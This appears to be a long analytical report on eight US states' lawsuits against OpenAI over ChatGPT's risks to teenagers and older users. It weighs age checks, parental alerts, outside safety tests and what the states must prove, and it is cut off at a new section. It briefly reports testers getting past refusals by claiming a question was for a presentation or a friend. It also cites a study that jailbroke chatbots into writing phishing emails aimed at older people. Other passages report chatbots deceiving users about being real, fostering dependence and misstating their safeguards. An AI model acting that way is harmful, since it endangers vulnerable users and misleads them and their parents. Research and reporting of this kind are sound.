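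In 2012 an Arkansas judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $1.2 billion over its marketing of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal. Nearly all of that came from the state's Medicaid fraud law, under which the judge counted about 239,000 prescriptions at $5,000 each. Under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the law Arkansas is now using against OpenAI, he counted 4,569 letters to doctors at $2,500 each, or about $11 million. The Medicaid penalty was larger mainly because he counted about 52 times as many violations, each penalized at only twice the rate. Arkansas's Supreme Court overturned both awards in 2014 for reasons unrelated to the counting.

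In Iowa, a company's course of conduct does not become several violations merely because the company repeats it to more than one person. According to Radar Digital, Iowa is seeking up to $40,000 per violation from OpenAI, and Idaho is seeking $5,000. Iowa's rate is four times Arkansas's, but a statement that reached 1,000 people might cost OpenAI $40,000 in Iowa and $10 million in Arkansas if the Arkansas court counted each person as a separate violation.

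Violations that hurt older people are also hard to count because someone has to establish who those people were. Arkansas could look for people over 60 who relied on OpenAI's assurances and were harmed, but it would probably find few. It could also estimate their number from OpenAI's records, though the company would surely object that an estimate doesn't show that anyone was hurt.

### Age, illness, isolation and trust

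According to Radar Digital, the states attribute users' vulnerability mainly to trust in an agreeable chatbot. The penalty provisions instead use age and disability, because a court can check a birth date much more easily than a person's state of mind. Isolation is another possible basis for vulnerability. The research suggests that age is a poor substitute for the other factors.

#### Age

Older people have been much less likely than younger people to use ChatGPT. *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (Sidoti and McClain, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 58% of adults under 30 had used it, compared with 10% of those 65 and over. The figure for older adults is probably higher now. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Having fewer older users means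 fewer opportunities for harm, but these figures don't measure how dangerous ChatGPT is for those who do use it.

In the four-week ChatGPT experiment by Fang and colleagues, older participants tended to be more emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end. But the participants were about 40 on average, so "older" often meant middle-aged, and the researchers did not design the experiment to explain the difference.

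#### Illness

Cognitive impairment is a more convincing explanation than age for the risks to older users. The best-known case involves a Meta chatbot, not ChatGPT. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In March 2025, Meta's flirtatious chatbot "Big sis Billie" assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet it and died three days later, as Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters.

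The death that the attorneys general linked to Meta in their December 2025 letter is almost certainly Wongbandue's. The only other older person among the six deaths in the letter was Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son was the one using ChatGPT. So the states had already cited two older victims, but neither had been misled by talking to ChatGPT.

A healthy 76-year-old would probably have doubted that Billie was real, or at least asked a relative about her. Wongbandue's family tried to stop him from going. His case shows that a chatbot's false statement about itself can be deadly to someone who can no longer judge whether it is true. A younger person with a brain injury could face the same danger, so the disability provisions fit it better than the age limits do.

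#### Isolation

AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, surveyed adults aged 45 and over for *Disconnected* (2025) and found that 40% were lonely. People in their forties and fifties were lonelier than those over 60.

Some isolated older people may be better off with a machine's company than with none. New York's Office for the Aging has given hundreds of people a talking tabletop robot called ElliQ, which chats with them and reminds them to take their medicine. Around 95% of users said it helped with their loneliness. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was no comparison group and people who disliked the robot could return it. ElliQ also has a much narrower purpose than ChatGPT.

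#### Trust

The evidence for trust as a risk factor is stronger. Participants in the experiment by Fang and colleagues who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. This finding is consistent with the states' theory and applies to users of any age. It doesn't prove that trust caused the dependence, since people may trust a chatbot because they already rely on it.

The University of Michigan's *National Poll on Healthy Aging* (2025) found that Americans aged 50 and over were closely divided over whether they trusted AI-generated information. More than half had used AI they could talk or type to, but that figure includes users of voice assistants such as Alexa.

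Impaired judgment and misplaced trust therefore look like the main dangers, with isolation making both worse because nobody is there to notice. Age matters mostly because some of these problems become more common with it. A skeptical 75-year-old with a close family is probably safer with ChatGPT than a 30-year-old having a manic episode. The states could make this argument without mentioning age, and it would fit the cases they are known to cite.

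### Fraud written with AI

The most direct experiment on AI and older people concerns fraud, which is not among the main harms reported from the eight complaints. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen got leading chatbots to write phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away information. They sent some of these emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked a link.

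An 11% success rate would be very profitable for a criminal who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. But the study did not compare the volunteers with younger people, so it doesn't show that age made them easier to fool. It also gives little support to a case against OpenAI. According to Reuters, which worked with the researchers, none of the emails that drew clicks came from ChatGPT. The test used only nine emails from five chatbots, too few to show that ChatGPT's were safer.

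Long conversations may be more dangerous than single emails. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared human and AI operators in week-long text conversations like those that romance scammers use to win a victim's confidence. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its final request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study was small and did not focus on older people, but it suggests that a machine can do the slow work of building trust that has made this kind of fraud expensive to run.

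The potential losses are large. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI's *Internet Crime Report*. That total covers all online crime, and nobody knows how much of it involved AI.

The states' central charge, that OpenAI deceived its customers, also would not cover fraud well. When a criminal uses ChatGPT to write to an 80-year-old, the criminal is the customer, and the victim may never have used ChatGPT or read OpenAI's statements about safety. A state could instead argue that helping fraudsters is unfair to consumers or contributes to a public nuisance.

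OpenAI can reasonably reply that ChatGPT also helps people avoid scams. In an October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. This is the company's own estimate, and one successful fraud can do more harm than three correct warnings can prevent. Still, checking a suspicious message is one of the most useful things an older person can do with a chatbot, and OpenAI began working with AARP in October 2025 to encourage it.

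### How the evidence compares with that for teenagers

The case about teenagers is much stronger than the case about older users on almost every point. Pew's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) found that 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used ChatGPT, about six times the share of people 65 and over who had ever tried it as of earlier that year. Adam Raine's parents have published long extracts from his chat log, and researchers have tested ChatGPT while posing as 13-year-olds. OpenAI also told parents that the product was suitable for teenagers, a specific assurance that the states can challenge.

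As far as public reporting shows, the states have no such evidence for older users. They refer generally to vulnerable people, and Arkansas also requests an additional penalty. Arkansas may be able to obtain that penalty if it later finds victims, because it doesn't have to name every victim when it sues. But neither the general reference nor the request shows that ChatGPT is especially dangerous to people over 60.

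The comparison may exaggerate the difference in risk between younger and older users. Parents search a dead teenager's phone and hire a lawyer, but the family of an 82-year-old with dementia may never check the chat log, and doctors may attribute confusion or a medication error to age. Researchers could repeat the tests that used fictional teenagers, this time posing as an older person with failing memory who asks the same question several times or believes the chatbot is a relative. OpenAI could also search its records for conversations in which a user seems confused about who is replying. Either would give a court better evidence about older users than a count by age.

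## Age checks and protections for teenagers

West Virginia reportedly makes the bluntest version of the states' case, that ChatGPT has no age verification and no guardrails. The claim about guardrails was wrong by October 2026, because OpenAI had spent more than a year adding protections for teenagers, and outside testers found that some of them worked. The claim about age verification is much closer to the truth, because a 13-year-old can still get the adult version by entering a false birth date.

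If a safeguard works less well than OpenAI told parents, the states can also treat the company's announcement of it as deceptive. Nebraska accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe for minors (Kleiber, 2026, *Nebraska AG Hilgers files lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging harm to children*).

### What OpenAI introduced, and when

| Protection | Date | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
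| Minimum age of 13, with parental permission under 18 | By 2023 | The user states an age and accepts the terms | OpenAI checks neither the age nor the permission |
| Break reminders | August 2025 | A message suggests a pause during a long session | The user can ignore it |
| Parental controls | September 2025 | A parent links to the teenager's account, limits its use and may receive alerts | The teenager must agree to the link and can end it |
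| Age prediction | January 2026 | Software estimates whether a user is under 18 | It can take a child for an adult |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Stricter rules, study tools and more alerts for users aged 13 to 17 | It covers only users whom OpenAI knows or suspects to be teenagers |

Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, the two minors in the best-known suicide cases, died in April and June 2025, when only the age rule existed. OpenAI can't use protections it added later to defend what it had already told parents. It had also had plenty of warning, including in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month, partly because nothing kept out children under 13.

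### Two outside tests

*Fake Friend*, an August 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, covers the period before most of the protections were introduced. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave each of them harmful advice, sometimes within minutes, with no visible adjustment for the age on the account. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the question was for a presentation or a friend.

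These three accounts are better evidence about age protections than the report's headline figure of 53% harmful replies. That figure came from OpenAI's service for developers, where the model was not given an account age. According to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, OpenAI replied that some conversations start out harmless and then move into sensitive territory. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a registered age of 13 made so little difference.

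The second test is much larger. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on October 7 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, compares the product before and after the August launch. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them between July 13 and August 17 and the rest between August 25 and September 28. Most of the accounts belonged to invented users aged 13 to 17. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to help.

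The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the protections work. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards operate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Only that January, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had backed a joint California ballot measure on children and AI.

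The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause every difference in the comparison. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed with one another.

News reports don't mention any of the eight complaints citing either test. The institute published its assessment only a week before the states sued, which left the states little time to cite it.

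### How ChatGPT decides who is a child

A company can ask users their age, estimate it from their behavior, or check an identity document or a photograph of their face. People usually mean this last method when they say "age verification". OpenAI asks all users their age and estimates it for many of them. It checks documents or photographs mainly for adults who want to leave the teen version after OpenAI's software has mistaken them for minors. During the institute's tests, ChatGPT never asked anyone to prove their age.

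The rule on parental permission is even weaker, because a teenager can sign up without a parent knowing. OpenAI had made no effort to enforce this rule, but relied on it in court when it argued that Adam Raine had used ChatGPT without permission.

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would direct users it identified as minors to a version of ChatGPT with stricter content rules, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. In January 2026, it introduced software that predicts a user's age from how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, what the conversations are about and the age the person gave. OpenAI said ChatGPT would default to the safer version when the prediction was uncertain.

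Any such system will classify some adults as children, and those adults have to send in a selfie or an identity document. It will also classify some children as adults, and those children lose every protection in the table that depends on age. OpenAI can misclassify fewer children if it accepts misclassifying more adults. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that the software had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

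The institute's results were worse. Its testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. They mentioned middle school homework, locker combinations and the start of puberty, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

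A week may be too short for software that relies partly on an account's history, but that software isn't needed to understand the words "I'm 13". In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised that users who "state their age is between 13 and 17" would get the teen version automatically. OpenAI may have meant the age a user gives when signing up, but many parents would assume that telling ChatGPT counts too.

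Verifying everyone's age would identify more children but reduce users' privacy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, which a contractor had held mostly for age checks. The states' case reflects this tension, since they accuse OpenAI both of doing too little to find out who is a child and of collecting too much information about children. OpenAI could ease the tension by acting on what users already tell ChatGPT, which requires no new data.

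### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. A parent who links accounts can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT won't open, and can switch off features such as voice and memory. The parent can't read the conversations but may get an alert if OpenAI detects a serious risk.

The controls were easy to avoid from the start. Geoffrey Fowler, then a *Washington Post* columnist, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "high risk" that October even with the controls in place. By September 2026 Quiet Hours did shut the app, but a teenager could reopen it by changing the time zone on the device.

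The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argued in August 2026 that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. That makes them a poor answer to the allegation that ChatGPT endangers children in general, although they can help attentive parents.

#### Whether the alerts work

Alerts are the most important control because only they bring in another person during a crisis. To find out what triggers them, the institute's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Posing as four teenagers aged 13 to 17, they spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The parents' accounts received no alerts. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), Fowler, who now works with the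 institute, tells parents to think twice about trusting the product.

Two accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Before the August launch, one produced two alerts from 990 prompts, 541 of which the psychiatrists thought called for a referral. The alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the other produced two alerts from 450 prompts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, so a teenager's first disclosure may not trigger one.

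OpenAI offered another explanation, telling the institute that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. It then added this to its help pages. The two accounts that produced alerts had both a long history and a long-standing link, so their alerts don't establish which of the two mattered. Some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. Those linked for longer support the institute's explanation, but the strength of that support depends on how many there were, which the institute did not publish.

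Either explanation is awkward for OpenAI, because parents had no way of knowing about the delay. The company also announced alerts for eating disorders on August 18 but did not switch them on until September 10. For those three weeks, a parent who relied on the announcement wrongly believed the alerts were working. The episode is small, but the states could prove it with those two dates, which makes it easier to prove than most of their allegations about deception.

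One tester's chatbot also said it wouldn't contact parents, although that account had alerts turned on. The statement resembles the false assurances in the Shamblin and Enneking cases, except that it understated the safeguards and they overstated them.

More alerts would not always make teenagers safer. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Automatically messaging him could have been the most dangerous response. A trained reviewer could look for another adult or an emergency service to contact, but that takes longer than sending an automatic email.

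### What changes inside ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of rules and features that OpenAI turns on within the ordinary product. The rules forbid the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or suggesting that it has feelings. Its Study mode gives hints instead of answers, and parents can schedule Study Hours, when new chats begin in that mode.

#### Replies to teenagers in crisis

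ChatGPT now refuses to provide much of what the 2025 researchers obtained. The institute found that ChatGPT generally did not give self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and refused every request for explicit sexual or romantic roleplay. Clinicians often judged its advice sound. When a supposed 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for help hiding her behavior from her mother, ChatGPT refused and told her to involve her mother and a doctor.

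It was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. These are the results for the 201 prompts that called for a referral:

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
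| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies, too few to show that the teen version made things worse overall. The decline in hotline referrals is more convincing, especially for depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. But ChatGPT urged teenagers to talk to an adult more often, the opposite of the secrecy from parents that Arizona alleges.

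Another change shows how hard these products are to adjust. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint, but afterward only 13% did. OpenAI probably cut the questions because critics had complained that they kept children talking. But a good adult would ask a child who mentions a deep cut whether they are safe, and the new version usually didn't. It still ended some of these conversations with an invitation to continue.

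The replies were about half as long as before but harder to read. On matched prompts, their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. The institute found no difference between the replies 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds received. This suits younger users poorly, since Common Sense Media had earlier found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely to trust a chatbot's advice, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

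#### Friendship and breaks

ChatGPT for Teens still sounds like a friend. When a tester said that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, it took their concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same sentence it had used before the launch. When asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed but mentioned that sleep is important. Brenna Bird's phrase "fake friend" fits these replies quite well, though they are far milder than those in the lawsuits.

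Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours sending almost 400 prompts across several chats saw none. The software seems to track the length of each chat separately, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could spend all evening on ChatGPT without a reminder.

### The allegations about children's data

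The states' claims about data concern what OpenAI collected from children, whether it had consent and what it did with the information. These claims do not require proof that a conversation hurt anyone. Radar Digital reports that the states are also seeking the deletion of user data.

The main federal law on children's privacy protects only those under 13, and a state must sue in federal court to enforce it. That helps explain why the eight states, which want to stay in their own courts, rely on state laws. OpenAI may argue that the federal law overrides those state laws, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2022, in a case against Google, that the federal law allows state claims consistent with it.

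**Arkansas** accuses OpenAI of collecting children's information without proper consent and keeping it too long. The state's Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act also covers teenagers up to 16, but it took effect only in July 2026. The claim under that act can therefore cover only about three and a half months of conduct before the suit, much of it after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

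**Montana** bases a separate privacy claim on data collection, particularly from minors. Bernard and Hendrix describe this collection as a recurring concern in the suits. Since October 2025, Montana's general privacy law has required companies to take reasonable care with users they know to be minors, or whose age they willfully ignore.

**Nebraska** relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, in force since January 2026. The act regulates design as well as data, and requires online services to give minors and their parents tools to limit minors' time on the service and the features that encourage heavy use. The weak break reminders and the time zone trick would be relevant to a claim under that requirement. OpenAI could challenge the act on free speech grounds. In 2023, an industry group used that argument to persuade a federal judge to block a similar California law.

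The states' data claims may depend heavily on what counts as OpenAI knowing that a user is a child. A company normally knows what its employees know or what is in its records. When ChatGPT tells a user that she is 13 while the account remains registered to an adult, her age is in OpenAI's records, but no employee may have read it. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot company knows a user's age in that situation, and the states' claims would be much stronger if courts decided that it does.

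The institute reviewed more than 31 OpenAI policies and related documents and found few privacy protections specific to teenagers. As with adults, OpenAI uses teenagers' conversations to train its models by default, though the teenager or a parent can opt out. Settings for personalized advertising were on by default in the testers' teen accounts, although free accounts for 13-year-olds showed no ads. OpenAI says on its help pages that it won't show ads to teenagers, but it doesn't commit to this in its binding legal documents.

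Deleting a conversation at a user's request keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove its influence on models that OpenAI has already trained. In 2022 federal regulators made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms it had built with children's data. Destroying ChatGPT's models would be far more disruptive, and a state judge is unlikely to order it when the judge could order OpenAI to delete stored conversations instead.

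### What OpenAI's figures on teenage use leave out

In response to much of this, OpenAI told the Associated Press that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

An average can stay low while some teenagers use ChatGPT for hours. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, if 95 spend 8 minutes a day on it and five spend two hours, the average is 13.6 minutes, but those five account for 44% of the total time. OpenAI's research found that a small group of users had a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. The company could show whether teenagers' use is similarly concentrated by publishing how many spend more than an hour or two a day on ChatGPT, and how many do so after midnight.

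The figures may also leave out some of the teenagers most at risk. If OpenAI counted only the accounts it recognizes as teenagers', it missed teenagers who gave a false age that its software didn't detect. These teenagers have none of the teen protections, and they may use ChatGPT differently from those who gave their real age.

The figure of nearly nine in ten leaves out about a tenth of teenage users. If about 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use ChatGPT, as Pew found in 2025, that is more than a million teenagers. They aren't all in danger, since many will be making silly pictures or asking about video games. The other nine-tenths aren't necessarily safe either, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork, as Adam Raine did at first, can also use it for comfort.

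The institute's tests support Common Sense Media's objection that ChatGPT can quickly do a student's homework. With Study mode off, ChatGPT for Teens showed a reminder about the mode in 91% of runs, then completed the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. Inside Study mode, a teenager could often choose "Show me the answer" or leave the mode by deleting a short prefix from the message.

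When a teenager has ChatGPT write a history essay in two minutes, that lowers OpenAI's average and would probably count as use for learning or productivity, so both figures look better the more efficiently ChatGPT does homework.

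## What the complaints offer as evidence and what it can show

The eight states seem to rely mostly on evidence that was already public, such as other people's lawsuits, OpenAI's own statements and warnings from insiders. News reports don't mention any tests the states ran or chat logs they obtained themselves. OpenAI's statements are the strongest evidence, because the company can't easily dispute its own words. They may be enough to prove that it misled the public, but they fall far short of proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

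The states may get better evidence in discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant documents. In Iowa's April request for outside lawyers, Blankinship acknowledged that claims like these would need extensive discovery and that no court had yet decided such a claim.

### Kinds of evidence

| Kind | Reported use in the eight suits | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
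| Private lawsuits | Iowa cites parents' suits over a suicide and an overdose | Which cases deserve investigation | One side's lawyers wrote them |
| Chat logs | Known only through private suits | What ChatGPT told one user | Excerpts can mislead, and one user may be unusual |
| OpenAI's statements and documents | Safety claims, age ratings, admissions about its agents | What OpenAI told the public, and part of what it knew | They rarely concern a particular injury |
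| Insiders' warnings | Claims that OpenAI tested its models too little | What managers had heard | Insiders may know only part of the story |
| Published research | Nebraska refers to research on critical thinking | How chatbots tend to behave | Few studies measure injuries |
| The states' own tests and residents' reports | None reported | How ChatGPT treats people in that state | |

The number of private suits adds little evidence beyond what the suits themselves contain. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts the total at around 80, including suits by states. That count is unofficial, and the site's list of states suing OpenAI includes Pennsylvania but links to a complaint against Character.AI. Even an exact count would partly reflect publicity, because families are more likely to search a phone and call a lawyer after reading about a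 similar case.

The empty last row is surprising because a state can test a chatbot with few resources. Before New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, state investigators posed as children, opened accounts and recorded what happened. Florida's prosecutors also had chat logs connected to a shooting in the state, according to the Florida Attorney General.

#### Shared text and local victims

Bernard and Hendrix did not estimate how much text the eight complaints share. Sharing text saves the states money, but it also lets OpenAI use a single factual error in that text against all of them.

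News reports do not identify a victim from any of the eight states. Adam Raine and Sam Nelson, whose parents' suits Iowa apparently cites, both lived in California. The states can still claim deception, which mainly requires that OpenAI's statements reached customers in the state. The lack of identified local victims is a bigger problem for the public nuisance claims, in which each state alleges that OpenAI endangered its own residents. Opsahl quotes Mike Hilgers as wanting a Nebraska jury to determine "what the Nebraska harm was", but news reports identify no victim from Nebraska.

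### Tracing allegations to their sources

Several of the reported allegations can be followed back to where they began, and some of them get weaker on the way.

For its account of Adam Raine's suicide, Iowa apparently relies on transcript excerpts that the Raines' lawyers chose for their complaint. At trial, the state would need the sealed transcripts themselves and a witness who could confirm they are genuine.

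A January 2026 SFGate report connects the overdose allegation to Sam Nelson. It was published four months before his parents sued, and its reporters had seen his chat logs. This makes it a better source than a complaint alone, although the logs came from his mother.

The states accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to put more of its computing power into safety research. They probably mean its July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. The evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge is good, but the research was about future AI, and few parents would have known of the pledge when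 deciding whether a 14-year-old could use ChatGPT.

Apple bases an app's age rating on the developer's answers to a questionnaire about its content. ChatGPT's 12+ rating therefore reflects what OpenAI told Apple, and it was lower than OpenAI's own minimum age of 13. The change to 13+ may mean little, because Apple replaced its 12+ category with a 13+ one in 2025. The rating is more useful to the states than the computing pledge because a parent would see it just before downloading ChatGPT, but it describes content in general and doesn't promise that every conversation will be safe.

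**The agents' break-ins.** According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of agents. The admissions are very strong evidence that the incident happened, but almost no evidence about how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager.

Florida's separate suit uses a well-chosen source. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, which carries the words "Built with safety in mind", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The Florida Attorney General replies, "Not so." The first footnote gives the page's address and the date the state last viewed it, June 1, 2026. OpenAI wrote the page itself, for parents. But the company had no parental controls until September 2025, so the page can't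 have misled the parents of anyone who died before then.

### What the states must prove

In a civil case the states generally have to show that their account is more likely true than not. Their deception argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe.
2. ChatGPT was not safe in the sense that customers would have understood.
3. OpenAI knew this, or should have known it.
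4. The statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

#### What OpenAI said

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states challenge both assurances to parents and a general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". OpenAI can answer that a phrase that general is puffery, the legal term for vague boasts no reasonable customer takes as fact. "Built with safety in mind" is close to puffery, since a company can have safety in mind and still do a bad job. A statement that parents will receive an alert in a particular situation is much easier to disprove.

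The states can also rely on what OpenAI left out, such as the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations.

#### Whether ChatGPT was safe

A product can be called safe even if people are sometimes harmed using it, as cars are. OpenAI makes the same point when it concedes that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The states therefore need to show that ChatGPT failed more often, or more seriously, than the assurances would have led a parent to expect, and a few terrible conversations aren't enough to show that.

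OpenAI's own test results are probably the best evidence for this, especially the 27% that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored on difficult conversations about psychosis and mania. A reasonable parent who was told that ChatGPT was safe would be unlikely to expect a score that low.

#### What OpenAI knew, and when

State laws differ most on what the company must have known. Arkansas's statute prohibits "knowingly" making certain false statements about a product, which fits Tim Griffin's accusation, quoted by Stan, that OpenAI "knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations". Idaho's covers a company that knew, or with due care should have known, that it was deceiving people. Iowa's is the easiest for a state to use, because its attorney general can win a court order or repayments over a false statement without proving that the company knew it was false. Iowa must prove intent, however,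 if it accuses OpenAI of hiding a fact.

OpenAI's published admissions are strong evidence of knowledge, but most of them came too late for the two deaths that Iowa apparently cites:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o warns that users may come to rely on it emotionally |
| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| May 2, 2025 | OpenAI explains how it missed the sycophancy in its April update |
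| May 31, 2025 | Sam Nelson dies |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o missed signs of delusion |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |

Only one of these admissions, the 2024 report, came before Raine's death, and it called for more research on emotional reliance without connecting that reliance to suicide. To prove that OpenAI already knew of a serious danger, the states will probably need internal records, such as those showing what staff did with the hundreds of warnings that the Raines say OpenAI's software produced about their son.

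A public admission also helps OpenAI, because the states can't easily accuse the company of hiding a weakness once it has announced it on its website. The states can reply that few parents read a technology company's blog. Their argument for concealment is strongest for the time between when OpenAI discovered a problem and when it announced it, and only internal records can show how long that was.

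Letters from attorneys general are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes a warning letter that 44 attorneys general sent to OpenAI and 11 other companies in August 2025. The letter mostly concerned sexual conversations with children, and its main evidence was Meta's internal documents. It gave OpenAI notice that the states were worried about chatbots, but it contained little information about ChatGPT.

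The states may already have some of OpenAI's internal records. Miller's *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (2026) reported in June that a coalition of attorneys general had demanded documents from the company on several subjects, including the safety of minors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cooperating. Neither report lists the states involved or says what the company handed over. Insiders could also provide evidence. In August 2026, 15 states asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers in their letter about Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

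#### Whether customers were likely to be misled

An attorney general usually doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statement. The consumer laws of Arizona, Iowa, Kansas and West Virginia cover deception whether or not it misled anyone. In Arkansas, a private person who sues under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act has to prove reliance and a financial loss, but the attorney general does not.

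The states still have to show that the statement mattered. Safety plainly matters to a parent, but OpenAI can point to its warnings, including ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. That notice is a reasonable answer to a complaint about bad tax advice but a poor one to a complaint about suicide. A parent would read it as a warning about wrong facts and wouldn't take it to mean that ChatGPT might help with a suicide note.

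Kansas faces a further difficulty because its law covers sales and other transactions "for value", as well as attempts to solicit them, but most people use ChatGPT for free. Kansas could argue that users' data counts as value, or that the free version is an advertisement for the paid one. Both arguments seem reasonable, but OpenAI will probably contest them.

### Why causing a death is harder to prove

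A family that sues over a death usually has to prove that the person would probably have lived if the company had acted properly. A state can win a deception claim without proving that, just as it can penalize a carmaker for false statements about its brakes without showing that the brakes caused a crash.

Kris Kobach compared the suits to those over tobacco and opioids, according to Opsahl. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* makes a similar comparison for Florida's separate suit, because the opioid cases focused on marketing and failure to warn. The comparison is good on legal strategy but poor on evidence, because researchers had measured how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and nobody has done the same for ChatGPT and suicide.

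That measurement matters because it gives the chance that a product caused a particular injury. If the product multiplies a risk by R, then on average the chance that it caused any one user's injury is (R − 1)/R:

| Risk multiplied by | Chance that the product caused a given case |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 15 | 93% |

Smokers are at least 15 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer, so smoking almost certainly caused any particular smoker's lung cancer. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by half, that would be a public health disaster, but based on the statistics alone, the chance that it caused any particular user's suicide would be only one in three. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning when it ruled against families who blamed the drug Bendectin for birth defects, because they could not show that the drug had more than doubled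 the risk.

A chat log can improve those odds. The formula treats every user as average, but a log may show that ChatGPT talked a particular person out of asking for help an hour before he died. The families' cases therefore depend heavily on transcripts.

The states have to prove causation for some of what they seek. To win damages, they must connect a loss to OpenAI's conduct, and their public nuisance claims require a real danger to residents' health. A right to repayment may be easier to prove, but repayment would not cover most of the harm, because it would return only subscription fees and a teenager on the free version paid none.

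### Users who were already in crisis

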